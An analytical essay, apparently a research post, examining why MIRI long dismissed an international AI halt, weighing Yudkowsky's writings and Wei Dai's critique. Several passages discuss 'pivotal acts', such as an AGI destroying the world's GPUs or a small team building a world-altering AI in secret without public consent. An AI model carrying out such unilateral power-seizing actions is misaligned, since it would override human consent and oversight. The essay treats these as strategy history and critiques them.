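People who want a technology may come to believe that nobody can stop it. That belief is comfortable because, if someone will build it anyway, the most responsible thing they can do is help build it well. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that common ways of talking about AI make its present course seem inevitable and therefore harder to contest. If MIRI came to judge a halt infeasible in this way, the feasibility explanation would accurately describe what MIRI thought, but MIRI's values would still be the underlying cause.

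This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose two plans each face five obstacles, and careful study has a 70% chance of finding a way around each one. Each plan then has about a 17% chance of success (0.7⁵). Someone who prefers the first plan's outcome might spend years on its obstacles and rate it at 17%, then glance at the second plan, see one obstacle with no obvious answer, and rate it near zero. The ratings would differ because the person had studied the first plan far more.

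In rough outline, MIRI worked on the obstacles to alignment for about two decades. It thought the difficulties of an international agreement were obvious, and its governance team went through them one by one only after 2023.

This has innocent explanations too. MIRI's small staff of mathematicians and programmers was better suited to working on alignment than on treaties. Some of the recent work would have been hard to do in 2010, when nobody knew that the most capable AIs would be trained on huge clusters of specialised chips that inspectors could count. It is also reasonable to study a promising plan more closely than a hopeless one, although a group that does so will be slow to notice if it has misjudged the plans.

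Torres's story complicates the idea that people first want superintelligence and then come to believe it is unstoppable. Kurzweil's book gradually persuaded Torres that nothing could stop science and technology, and that belief led Torres to embrace the singularity. Ten years later Torres was a research assistant on Kurzweil's next book. The belief may also have come first for others who both want superintelligence and think it unstoppable.

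The way Torres left the movement fits the critics' theory better. Torres gave the Truthdig audience three reasons for leaving: reading scholars with very different outlooks, finding the philosophical arguments for longtermism weaker than expected, and learning how often utopian movements had turned violent. None of these concerns whether governments can stop a technology, yet Torres now rejects the idea that AI is unstoppable. If Torres gave up that belief because the vision had lost its appeal, the appeal must have been helping to sustain it. This is one person's recollection, though, and Torres may have had other reasons for giving it up.

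### Telling motivated belief from honest error

MIRI's known errors mostly favoured building superintelligence, which is some evidence for this view, because honest errors should fall on both sides while motivated errors should favour what the person wants. Its founders thought intelligence would bring morality, Yudkowsky expected his own team to succeed within about a decade, and from 2017 MIRI overestimated its confidential research. It also underestimated how seriously the public would take the danger, which made a halt look worse than it was. Yudkowsky made at least one pessimistic mistake when he predicted, according to Truthdig, that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. Even that error gave him a reason to hurry, because a friendly superintelligence might have prevented the disaster if it came first.

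This pattern is suggestive, but most people who start ambitious projects overestimate them, including people with ordinary goals. MIRI's leaders also reached conclusions they must have hated, which people who believe whatever suits their hopes do not usually do. By 2022 they thought their own research had failed and that nearly everyone else's did not address the main problem.

The timing of MIRI's change of view fits both an honest error and a motivated belief. People would be expected to correct an honest error when new evidence arrives, but to keep a motivated belief until the wish behind it fades. In 2023 the public reaction was better than MIRI had expected, and MIRI revised its view of politics within the year, although it still wanted a superintelligence eventually. This looks like the correction of an honest error. But MIRI had already lost hope in alignment by then, so dismissing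 a halt no longer protected any route to the future it wanted, and a motivated belief would also have been easy to drop.

The most useful evidence would be what MIRI's staff wrote when someone proposed stopping AI while they still had hope in alignment. If they usually replied that a halt would be undesirable, that would greatly strengthen the values explanation. If they replied that it was impossible, it would matter whether they had examined the question or assumed the answer. It would also help to know what people who feared AI but did not want superintelligence thought. If those people also considered a halt hopeless in 2010, MIRI could have reached the same view without being swayed by its values.

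Given the evidence considered so far, MIRI's values more plausibly led it to neglect studying a halt than to believe something it had good reason to doubt. Neglect would also explain why the same people judged their own research so harshly while saying so little about international agreements.

### What the values decide now

MIRI's values more clearly affect the kind of halt it wants. Torres agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone and that its development should stop, but wants the halt to be permanent. Torres gives two reasons, either of which would be enough. First, control is impossible. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares a guarantee of safety for a system that keeps rewriting itself to a perpetual motion machine. Second, even a perfectly controlled superintelligence would bring about the future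 Yudkowsky hopes for, in which posthumans replace the human species.

MIRI must reject both reasons to want a temporary halt, and only the second is about values. Someone who shared all of MIRI's hopes but agreed with Yampolskiy would want a permanent ban on superintelligence, perhaps alongside a large programme of human enhancement. Someone who is not a transhumanist could also prefer a temporary halt if they thought a safe superintelligence would do more good than harm, for instance by curing diseases.

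The role of enhancement in the plan owes more to transhumanism. In the January 2025 interview, as quoted by All Israel News, Yudkowsky imagined enhanced humans building a "super engineer" and perhaps using it to upload themselves into computers. They would work there for a thousand years while a day or three passed outside, then produce a superintelligence that is "actually supposed to be nice". This is MIRI's old plan for a pivotal act, preceded by a halt and a generation of enhanced people. Few people would choose this way out of a halt unless they already found uploading attractive.

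Whether to halt AI at all depends much less on these values. A reviewer in Arc of Yudkowsky and Soares's book strongly disagreed with their transhumanism, and thought they had played it down to build a broader coalition, but still considered it unwise to dismiss their argument. Torres also wants a halt, but regards the future they hope for as a form of extinction. People with such different values can agree to stop now because they agree about what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do. They disagree about what should come afterwards, and some would consider what MIRI counts as success to be the disaster that the halt was meant to prevent.

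## The view that the earlier plan was a strategic mistake

MIRI's leaders may have neglected a halt simply because they were bad at strategy, as Wei Dai argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a LessWrong post from late 2025. Dai criticizes MIRI's plan of about 2013, under which a small group would build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world. He expects the plan's defenders to say that nobody could know how hard alignment was without trying it, so the attempt was worthwhile in case it proved easy. Dai thinks the plan was bad given what people already knew, and would have been bad even if alignment had been easy.

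MIRI gives a narrower reason for opposing such plans today. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page of the online supplement to their book, that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build a superintelligence, because neither group knows how to determine what it will want. A breakthrough in alignment would remove that argument, but most of Dai's would still apply. Bensinger said he would prefer the older plan if task AIs were easy to make safe, but that preference relies on the point Dai disputes.

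### Dai's objections

Dai complains that MIRI was "rolling their own metaethics". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, and the phrase echoes a warning among programmers against inventing your own encryption. An AI that did exactly what its builders intended would still do harm if their intentions rested on a false theory of value. According to Dai, Yudkowsky claimed to have solved metaethics and wrote that he would not "flinch from" tackling every philosophical problem in Friendly AI by himself. Dai thinks nobody working to a deadline should build into an AI a philosophical position that most professional philosophers consider wrong.

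One participant in the discussion asked what Dai would say to someone who thinks academic philosophy is too broken to defer to. The participant pointed out that most people believe in God, so anyone who wants the truth must sometimes reject what most people think. But the participant also conceded that being sure others are wrong is different from being sure of your own answer. This concession largely supports Dai's argument, because someone who builds an AI has to act on their own answer.

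Dai also expects any design to have "illegible" safety problems, flaws that are hard to notice or to explain to the people in charge. If a design has 20 hidden flaws and a small team has a 90% chance of finding each one, the team will find them all only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A large research community with a 99.5% chance of finding each would find them all about 90% of the time. Dai concludes that the plan is pointless if the small team is careful, because it would never trust its work enough to switch the AI on, and that a team willing to switch it on would be reckless.

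Dai's evidence comes from cryptography. Some published proofs that a system was secure were studied by other experts with every incentive to find mistakes, yet years later someone found that the proof assumed something false, for instance about what an attacker could do. Dai would want thousands of first-rate researchers to examine an AI design for years or decades. MIRI's plan ruled that out because it depended on speed and secrecy.

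Another participant thought this argument went too far. Cryptographers do produce systems that are probably quite secure, and the fact that many amateurs overrate their own systems does not show that an expert can never know when one is safe. Yudkowsky also set himself a high standard. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, he said that if a team could show a superintelligence had a 90% chance of working, the team should put in slightly more effort and reach 99.99999%. He doubted that statistical testing could reach even 90%. But Dai is worried about failures the team has not thought of, which such a calculation would not cover.

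MIRI's later conduct is only a partial test of the objection. Around 2011 Carl Shulman, who took part in the early debates, argued that a small team could be set up to "stop and abandon a line of research" that it could not show to be safe. Habryka thinks MIRI proved Shulman right by giving up its confidential programme. But MIRI gave it up because the research was failing. It never had a finished design that looked safe but might not have been, which is the situation Dai fears.

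Two of Dai's objections would apply even to a design with no flaws. The builders would at some point hold enough power to change or destroy the world. Most people, if they had known of the plan, would not have trusted MIRI or any similar group with that power, so it would have had to act without their consent. Dai compared this with the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want nobody to build superintelligence without broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. One participant had signed the statement but still said that the builders should probably go ahead if they had a real solution and a fair process for deciding how to govern the AI. Dai asked what that process was and whether anyone had written it down, because he thought a fast and secret project could not have a fair process.

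The last objection is that the plan drew rivals into the race. Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk that Yudkowsky gave in 2000. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced him to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes answers that Dai conflates Yudkowsky's attempt to build a Friendly AI with his public warnings about superintelligence. He counts the introduction to Thiel as part of the warnings. The 2000 talk was part of neither effort, because Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was dangerous. Byrnes doubts that DeepMind's founders were racing MIRI, since they probably did not expect it to build anything powerful. In 2004, Dai himself had urged MIRI to publicise the danger.

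Byrnes is persuasive about DeepMind, but Dai also claims, without giving an example, that the plan made it hard for people who wanted a pause to get attention or money. The best support for this claim is an argument that a commenter made at the time under a 2011 post by Dai: it is hard to campaign against AI "while you're trying to build an AI yourself".

### Enhancement first

The earlier plan was a mistake only if a better option was available, and Dai had proposed alternatives as early as 2004. He suggested that MIRI might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and by exploring other routes to superintelligence, such as studying human thought and planning for when technology could amplify it.

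MIRI's circle thought of AI development as a race. A December 2004 message on the transhumanist mailing list SL4, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, says that humane life will survive only if someone builds a Friendly AI before someone else "hacks together" an AI that improves itself out of control. The message adds that a Friendly AI is harder to build, which puts the people trying to build one at a disadvantage.

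Dai made this handicap central to his case in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (Dai, 2011). He was not proposing relinquishment, since he assumed that humanity would want a friendly superintelligence sooner or later. But he thought people seemed just barely smart enough to build an unfriendly one, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if exactly the same intelligence were enough to build a friendly one. If the task needed ten people with IQs of 200, he argued, nobody should attempt it until such people existed.

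He therefore proposed investing in ways to produce many more people at von Neumann's level, by cloning or embryo selection. Until they grew up, he proposed reducing other risks, "for example by attempting to delay all significant AI efforts". He also mentioned drugs, neurosurgery and brain emulation. He thought that if this went wrong, the people or emulations in charge afterwards would at least have partly human values.

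A commenter predicted that MIRI's supporters would object that enhancement was too slow, because economic and political pressure would lead people to build an unsafe AI within a few decades if they already could. The answer in the same thread was that Friendly AI was probably too slow as well. If an unsafe AI is 30 years away, a Friendly AI, which is at least as hard to build, is at least 30 years away given equal effort. Enhancement might take 20 years or 60, because its difficulty is unrelated to that of AI.

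This is a good argument for not relying entirely on Friendly AI, but a weaker one for thinking that enhancement would have arrived in time. In 2011 nobody could clone a person, and geneticists were still looking for the genes that affect intelligence. Even children conceived in 2012 would not turn 20 until 2032 or 2033, and in 2023 MIRI's researchers gave 2032 as their median date for AGI. Dai's alternative depended on the delay as much as on the geniuses, but he mentioned the delay in brackets and did not say who would bring it about.

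Others had reached a similar view. Dai reported in 2011 that Justin Shovelain had separately circulated a draft arguing for "IA first" (intelligence amplification first), and that most of the two dozen people who saw it agreed or nearly agreed. Shovelain presumably chose the readers, so this was not a fair poll of MIRI's community, but it does show that people there knew of the idea and took it seriously. Dai was surprised that so few were arguing for building AI first. The fullest defence he could find was a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky rejected enhancement without much confidence.

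Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, replied on 27 September 2013 in his series *AI Risk and Opportunity*, using notes that Shovelain had sent him. He doubted that Friendly AI required IQs of 200. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably manage it in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not in a "death race" with the easier problem of unfriendly AI. If they failed, he expected the cause to be poor reasoning or poor philosophy, and he was not confident that skill in either field improved much above an IQ of about 140. His main concern was that enhancement would speed up science and the economy in general. He leaned, sadly, towards thinking that a slower world had a better chance.

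Muehlhauser's answer to enhancement is close to an argument for a halt. His estimate holds only if there is no race, and the 50 to 150 years he allowed are longer than most people at MIRI thought they had. He even listed a global government strong enough to prevent AGI among the stable outcomes the world might reach. He then asked readers to suppose they preferred Friendly AI to that outcome, and discussed ways to get it, including research, enhancement, emulation and better political institutions, but not a campaign to stop AI.

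The supposition somewhat supports the values explanation, since Muehlhauser set the other outcome aside as less desirable without discussing whether anyone could achieve it. But he called the post a quick sketch and noted that others at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of it. One reader's response anticipated what Yudkowsky and Soares believe now. The reader thought ordinary people could probably build a Friendly AI, and asked how often a team that believed it had succeeded would be right and whether smarter people would be right more often.

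Enhancement then dropped out of the discussion. Dai did not pursue it, partly because Shovelain seemed to be making progress, and he recalls no later public debate about Shovelain's draft. He suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI contributed to this but says he has no direct evidence. A participant in the 2025 discussion remembered another cause. When this person said that someone should fund enhancement, others replied that MIRI was surely already working on it.

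### Whether a halt was the better bet

Byrnes thinks Dai's list of faults doesn't answer the case for building a Friendly AI, which, as he understood it, was always that the plan was very bad but every other plan was worse. He also thinks almost any project would have the same faults. If an international body built a superintelligence, it would still have to rely on disputed philosophy and would still miss hidden problems, and a few of its staff would still end up with enormous power. If it waited for the world's consent, someone else would build one first. Byrnes expects such a body to do no better than the MIRI of 2010, and probably much worse.

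Byrnes asked what Dai would have done instead, and Dai quoted his 2011 proposal. Byrnes doubted that more geniuses would help. As for the proposed delay, he believes people can build a superintelligence with good ideas and fairly little computing power. If so, a government could postpone it but not prevent it. Someone who expects it to take huge clusters of chips should be more hopeful, because inspectors can find those.

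The earlier model, which uses invented numbers, can illustrate how much Dai's objections would change the comparison. It gave alignment research a 20% chance of leading to a good future and a halt a 2% chance. Suppose the 20% covers only the technical problem, and the builders also have a 50% chance of getting the philosophy right, 50% of avoiding hidden flaws, and 70% of using their power well. Alignment research's chance of leading to a good future then falls to 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 3.5%. That is still higher than the halt's 2%, but the ratio has dropped from ten to one to less than two to one. If MIRI could have doubled the halt's chances to 4% by campaigning for it, the halt would have been the better choice.

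So Dai's objections could have reversed MIRI's decision only if MIRI also had some hope that a campaign would work. MIRI's low opinion of politics therefore matters even if Dai is right about everything else. There were respectable reasons for that opinion. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* relays an argument by the blogger Scott Alexander that safety campaigners would mainly slow down the United States and the most careful companies, leaving others to build advanced AI first. This argument was weaker in 2011, when DeepMind was a year old and OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist. A campaign then would have had fewer companies to fight, but also no impressive AI to point to.

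### Who was going to build it

The objections about power and consent are strongest if MIRI meant to build the AI itself, which Habryka disputes. Dai's post originally described a plan "to take over the world", but he changed this to "world-altering" after discussing it with Habryka and Taylor. Habryka sees an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and publishing advice for whoever is going to build a powerful AI anyway, which he does himself. He could not rule out that MIRI had also hoped to build one, but he thought it unlikely and objected to people treating it as common knowledge.

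Taylor's recollections fall between the two. She remembers her colleagues encouraging pivotal acts in general, but she never learned how far MIRI expected to carry one out itself. She also remembers that they expected whoever built the first task AI to be far ahead of everyone else. With that lead, the AI could be much less efficient than it might have been and still do its job. A lead that large would also give a few people a great deal of power, whoever they were.

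Yudkowsky's 2013 remarks support Dai, at least for that year. He told Open Philanthropy that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". The work did not have to happen at MIRI itself, he said, but he had never had much hope of handing safety results to another project at the last minute. The builders would need to have worked from the start with far more concern than any AI project then showed. Since no such project existed, MIRI or something very like it would have had to become one.

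Dai's other objections do not depend on this dispute, because disputed philosophy and hidden flaws would be just as dangerous in someone else's AI. Habryka became more convinced that there had been a real strategic debate. After rereading the old threads, he thought people had argued against options, such as enhancement, that now look like much better bets. He credited Dai with saying so at the time, and gave Yudkowsky some credit for admitting that he might be wrong.

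### Overconfidence and the feasibility judgments

Dai attributes the mistake to Yudkowsky's repeated overconfidence. Yudkowsky sometimes took years to give up a plan, and Dai thinks the next one was often seriously wrong too. Dai still ranks him in at least the top 1% of people for being able to change his mind at all.

Overconfidence is compatible with the feasibility explanation, because it would explain why MIRI misjudged the chances of its two options. It can also fit the values explanation, since people are often overconfident about what they want. But Dai's examples include Yudkowsky's views on decision theory and altruism, and hoping for superintelligence gave him little reason to prefer one answer on those subjects. This looks more like a general habit of overconfidence than wishful thinking about one technology.

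A participant who agreed that Yudkowsky was somewhat overconfident warned against reading too much into his choice of work, because a person can work seriously on only one or two things and may knowingly choose one that is unlikely to succeed. This participant works almost entirely on projects that will be useful only after several decades, without being confident that there are several decades left. MIRI's account is similar, in that MIRI claims only to have had more hope in alignment than in a halt.

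MIRI may then have erred by being too sure that politics was hopeless. One participant, who came to the field around 2011 and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015, recalled thinking that AI research would keep accelerating and "we can't stop this". The participant wanted the research to stop but assumed that only an AI could stop it, so the aim was to work out how to build a minimal AI that could do so. Looking back, the participant saw many flaws in this reasoning and no longer knew why it had seemed convincing.

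Taylor remembers the same assumption inside MIRI. Her colleagues discussed weaker technologies, including a limited form of nanotechnology, and concluded that any pivotal act would need an aligned AI. Habryka now counts the international ban MIRI is seeking as a pivotal act, so MIRI has since dropped that requirement. Dai adds that destroying the world's GPUs, one of the acts people discussed, would have achieved little by itself because everyone would have started making new ones the next day. The AI's builders would have needed a way to stop the world from replacing them, which is much the same problem a treaty has to solve.

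These memories fit the feasibility explanation and also support Dai's criticism of it. People believed that nobody could stop AI, and they seem to have assumed this without investigating it. None of those who shared these memories mentions a colleague arguing that a halt would be undesirable. However, the memories come from a few people, not including Yudkowsky or Soares, and describe events from roughly a decade earlier.

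Critics told MIRI that its strategy was poor. In 2012 Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out his complaints in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Muehlhauser granted that each complaint was either correct or one that MIRI had not yet answered clearly in writing. At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky said that he, Dario Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was. They then asked whether MIRI should be building its own AI, whether mathematicians were the right people to recruit, and whether safety had to be designed in from the start. These questions were about how to make AI safe, so answering them would not have led MIRI to consider a halt.

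### What Dai does not remember

A participant in the discussion wrote that no one should build AGI, but that if someone was going to do it anyway, it might be right to build an aligned one first. Dai answered that he would be more tempted to excuse MIRI if it had said, while pursuing its plans, that no one should build AGI. He did not recall MIRI saying this, and a couple of AIs he asked found no such statement from before its change of policy. He would not endorse the participant's position himself, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless.

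Dai had followed and argued with MIRI since 2004, so his memory deserves some weight. The search deserves much less weight, because Dai needed 30 to 60 minutes to find one remark of Yudkowsky's that he already remembered. He also noted how hard it had become to document things that every LessWrong reader knew twelve years before. MIRI kept much of its work confidential after 2017, and its staff may have said such things only to one another.

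If MIRI did stay silent, its leaders might have thought it pointless to say that nobody should build AGI, disagreed with the statement, or never considered it. The silence would be hardest to excuse if they agreed with the statement and merely thought a halt was impossible, because they could have made it without expecting anyone to listen. Yudkowsky did this in TIME in 2023, when he called for a moratorium that he did not expect governments to adopt. A single clear statement of this kind from before 2023 would show that Dai's memory is wrong.

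## What MIRI said about stopping AI before 2023

Wei Dai could not recall MIRI saying, before its change of policy, that nobody should build AGI. Yudkowsky came close in June 2022, nine months before his TIME article. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he imagined the most powerful developers all refraining from "the suicidal thing". He did not ask them to refrain, because he thought that would only delay everyone's death. MIRI had lost hope in its own plan by then, so the remark is weak evidence of what MIRI would have said in 2010.

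He had been writing about stopping or slowing AI since at least 2006. For each text, we can ask whether he thought a halt would be good and whether he thought people could achieve one. If the feasibility explanation is right, we should find him writing that a halt would be good but impossible. If the values explanation is right, we should find him objecting even to a halt that worked. The strategic-error explanation depends on how well he supported his view of whether a halt was feasible.

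A person's writing is only indirect evidence of their motives. Someone who dislikes the idea of a halt can avoid an argument by calling it impossible, and someone who wants one may never mention it because it seems hopeless. Texts that Yudkowsky did not write for the public therefore deserve extra weight, as do conclusions that went against his sympathies.

### The 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky (2008) gave his fullest early view on stopping AI in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. Its views are slightly older, since a draft, Yudkowsky (2006), is dated 31 August 2006.

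He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a legislature, an electorate or the world's countries. A unanimous strategy fails if even a few people defect, and he considered such strategies unworkable. He thought that speeding up a good technology is usually a local strategy, while slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian and halting one tends to require unanimity. He therefore ruled out a halt before looking at what halting AI in particular would involve.

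He preferred local strategies because they are easier to carry out. Raising a hundred million dollars is hard, he wrote, but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change. (MIRI never came near raising that much, which would have covered more than 50 years of spending at its 2017 rate.) A majoritarian strategy takes decades. It also needs luck, a public already willing to listen, and founders who devote their lives to building a movement.

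This is a fair description of the campaign MIRI began in 2023. Its researchers' median date for AGI was then 2032, which left nine years for a job that Yudkowsky had said takes decades. If MIRI had started when the chapter came out, it would have had 24 years. That counts in favour of the strategic-error explanation, although there is little sign that the public was willing to listen in 2008, 14 years before ChatGPT.

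Yudkowsky did consider legal limits on using supercomputers for AI research. He would not argue for them, because he doubted they would do much good and expected AI researchers to fight them hard. He would not oppose them either, since he did not expect a Friendly AI project to need the largest machines. He could imagine governments controlling a few extremely expensive computers. But ordinary computers, unlike enriched uranium, were everywhere, and he thought only a lack of knowledge was preventing people from building a dangerous AI.

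Developers of the most capable AIs now need very large, expensive clusters, the kind of equipment he thought governments might be able to control. His mistake about hardware was common at the time, and it made a halt look harder than it does now. His indifference to the limits is also evidence against the idea that he wanted nothing to impede superintelligence, though indifference was easy for him because he thought the limits would not affect his own side.

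The chapter also covers human enhancement. Yudkowsky assumed that minds smarter than ours will exist one day, and asked whether people could enhance themselves before anyone built an AI. He advised readers to ask whether such a plan is possible before asking whether it is desirable, so that they don't become attached to an impossible one. He wrote that he might "switch jobs" if enhancement proved easier and safer than AI, so he was not committed to AI as such. But enhancement leads to the same transhumanist future, and the remark does not show that he would have postponed that future for long.

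His advice about the order of the questions may explain why he so seldom wrote about whether a halt would be good. Once he had decided that a halt was impossible, he had no reason to ask whether it was desirable. The rule protects against wishful thinking, but it also makes a mistaken "impossible" hard to catch, because people rarely recheck options they have ruled out.

### Wanting more time in 2013

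In June 2013 Yudkowsky asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether a slow world economy might be good news for Friendly AI (FAI). He had grown up seeing economic growth as a huge part of human welfare, and he still saw it that way for an ordinary future. But he thought the real future depended on a race between Friendly and unfriendly AI, and that growth favored unfriendly AI. He argued that Friendly AI research needed a long series of insights, each building on the last, so extra people would not speed it up much. Developers of unfriendly AI could divide the work among many people and use computing power to make up for what they didn't understand.

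An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose developers produce an unfriendly AI once they have spent a total of 100 times this year's research budget, and the budget grows as fast as the economy. This would take about 41 years if the economy grows 4% a year, and about 70 years if it grows 1%. If Friendly AI takes 50 years of step-by-step work at either growth rate, its researchers would finish about nine years too late with 4% growth and about 20 years early with 1%.

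Yudkowsky wrote that he wished he had more time, and that he would prefer a world in which unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one in which it was due in 2035. At the present rate, some 1.2 billion people would die in those 20 years, and someone who could not bear to wait for the benefits of superintelligence would hardly have wished for such a delay. His conclusion went against his upbringing, which makes it more credible. His preference does not show whether he feared a permanent halt, because he wanted the extra time so that someone could finish a Friendly AI.

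He added that deliberately trying to slow the world economy would probably have a tiny effect and might be risky. He was only asking whether a good person should pass up chances to increase economic growth. He had some ideas for raising growth but was reluctant to write them up because they might work.

Yudkowsky's readers noticed that growth was a poor measure of what he cared about. One pointed out that a cold war between the United States and China would slow the economy while speeding up military research. Another asked whether dumber politicians would help. Someone, probably Yudkowsky himself, replied that lower science funding would be welcome if economic growth stayed the same and nothing else got worse.

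That reasoning could easily have led him to propose slowing AI research itself, which was a tiny part of the economy in 2013 and would have cost much less to slow than everything at once. He did not propose this in the post. He plainly wanted the delay, so he seems more likely to have neglected the idea than opposed it.

### What MIRI wrote in 2017

By 2017, MIRI expected AGI sooner than it had before. That year it kept some of its new research private, partly to avoid hastening AGI and leaving less time for alignment. It also wanted other research groups to lean towards withholding results that might hasten AGI if published. MIRI evidently still thought delaying AGI was good.

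In the same strategy update, MIRI planned to talk to OpenAI, DeepMind, other safety researchers and funders. It reasoned that if AGI was coming soon, few important new developers would appear before then, so its relationships with the existing ones mattered more. MIRI did not mention a halt or propose approaching governments. This omission is hard to interpret, though by Yudkowsky's 2008 reasoning, a shorter deadline was a reason to drop any plan that needed a mass movement.

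*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which Yudkowsky wrote that November, is much more revealing. An AI researcher had asked him what a good AGI project would look like, and he graded projects on criteria such as leadership, secrecy and resources. MIRI did not publish the document until 2022, so he was probably less guarded in it than in a public post.

For resources, he considered a two-year lead over everyone else "adequate". The next level up was "excellent", a project that most good researchers want to join and few want to compete with. The highest level, which he called "unrealistic", was a single worldwide project with vastly more computing power and researchers than anyone else, while something kept rival projects from starting. It could always choose a design that people understand over a more powerful one, and could spend an extra ten years or more on alignment.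 He wrote that humanity's "surviving cousins", in branches of history that had turned towards more competent civilizations centuries ago, were doing it this way.

That is close to a halt with one exception. He clearly thought a sensible world would do it, but he told his readers not to attempt it. His first reason was that they could not get suitable people put in charge, and would only create a more dangerous competitor building an unaligned AGI. His second was that if such a project did align its AI, its leaders might use it to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

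The second reason is that Yudkowsky expected whoever ran the first task AI to have a veto over everything people later did with AGI, including uploading, enhancing human intelligence and building an AI to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. If they blocked these things, nearly all the value of the future could be lost forever. He imagined a universe in which 99.9% of thinking beings have no civil rights because people on Earth once voted that emulations were not real people. He thought this might well be much worse than an unfriendly AI turning everything into paperclips. He named Trump, Putin and the UN Security Council among those who should not control the project.

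This is the strongest support in these texts for the values explanation, because here Yudkowsky objected to what governments might do if they succeeded. Strictly, he objected to governments controlling an AGI, and nobody would have one under a halt. But much of his objection applies to a halt too, because the governments that enforced it would also decide whether anyone could ever build a superintelligence, and perhaps whether anyone could enhance people. Under MIRI's draft treaty, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force indefinitely. If Yudkowsky feared such a veto in 2017, he had a reason to dislike a halt even if he had thought it would work. However, he listed the practical reason first and gave no sign that he would have changed his advice without his objection to government control.

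### The 2021 conversation

In September 2021 Yudkowsky held an online chat with invited guests, most of them anonymous, and MIRI later published the transcript. One guest asked whether technical or social difficulties made him so gloomy, and he said technical ones. He thought that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI three months or two years later unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

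The guest replied that this sounded like a large-scale coordination problem, since humanity as a whole can't agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky said he hadn't really been considering a world in which it could. He had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in its computing industry and made powerful computers only at one hidden base, but "Earth was never going to go down that route". So he called the problem technical because he had already ruled out the political solution. He mentioned in passing that the political solution would require governments to risk nuclear war, and 18 months later that condition became part of his proposal in TIME.

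Another guest asked whether it was hopeless to try to make the public afraid of AI research. Yudkowsky doubted that fear would delay AI by more than a few months or years, and asked what purpose the delay would serve if everybody died at the end. He worried that people would be just as afraid of a project that had found a way to align its AI, or that officials would conclude they had to build AGI before another country did. He said he didn't want to dismiss the whole strategy, but he could not see how it would end in victory.

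Someone then mentioned genetic manipulation of humans, which public opposition had presumably slowed by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor precedent, because the public's crude reaction had blocked even the good forms of the technology and driven research to other countries. But anyone who wanted to stop a technology would find decades of crude opposition encouraging. The precedent is poor only if some version of the technology needs to go ahead. Yudkowsky thought one did, though his remark doesn't show whether this was because he wanted the future it would bring or because he believed only an aligned AGI could end the danger.

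It also creates a difficulty for his current plan, in which genetically enhanced researchers solve alignment during a halt. He needs the public to fear AI enough to stop it but still let scientists edit embryos for intelligence.

When Yudkowsky asked what a delay would be for, he was judging it by whether humanity survived in the end. His question was not really about feasibility and had little to do with transhumanism. Many people would think a two-year delay worth a campaign even if everyone died afterwards, because it would give nearly eight billion people a combined total of almost 16 billion more years of life. Yudkowsky did not suggest human enhancement as an answer in that exchange, though he had written about it in 2008 and now gives it as the main use of a halt.

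When MIRI published the chat, Yudkowsky added a note because Andrew Critch, another researcher, had reminded him that this kind of pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since people who think coordination is impossible won't try to coordinate. Yudkowsky agreed that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world, and said his pessimism was about what would happen once the technology had spread further. MIRI had been warning about AI for longer than almost anyone, so its view that politics was hopeless may have discouraged more people than most such opinions do.

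### "AGI Ruin"

In the fourth point of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that humanity could not just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs were everywhere and researchers kept improving their algorithms and publishing them. He expected that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to, followed later by weaker ones. If all the powerful developers held back, that would delay the danger but not remove it, unless progress in computer hardware and software came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth".

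That condition is the core of what MIRI now proposes. Its draft treaty limits access to chips and prohibits research that makes training more efficient. Yudkowsky therefore already knew in June 2022 what a halt would have to include, before he called for one in March 2023. As evidence that nobody was close to cooperating, he said that the leaders of some large developers, such as Facebook AI Research, openly scorned talk of AGI safety. This was a good reason to expect no voluntary agreement among companies. But governments can overrule companies, and he did not discuss in that passage whether they might.

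On whether a halt would be good, he distinguished between the difficulty of solving alignment before a deadline and the difficulty of getting it right on the first attempt that really mattered. He thought either one alone would be a grave threat to humanity. He expected ordinary science to succeed if researchers had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but a halt could provide only the time. So he had grounds to think a halt would help a great deal without being enough, a view compatible with wanting one.

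### Whether the pivotal act was already a halt

Arguably, MIRI had planned for years to stop everyone else's AI, using an AGI rather than a treaty. A pivotal act was meant to keep anyone from building an unsafe superintelligence, and the usual example in *AGI Ruin* is an AGI that burns all the world's GPUs. MIRI (2017) wrote in its appeal that it expected AGI to come before any other technology that could end what it called the "acute risk period", although a footnote added that less likely paths deserved some resources too. When MIRI explained its change of strategy after ChatGPT, it still wanted to end that period, and it hoped that humanity might take on "a new megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period".

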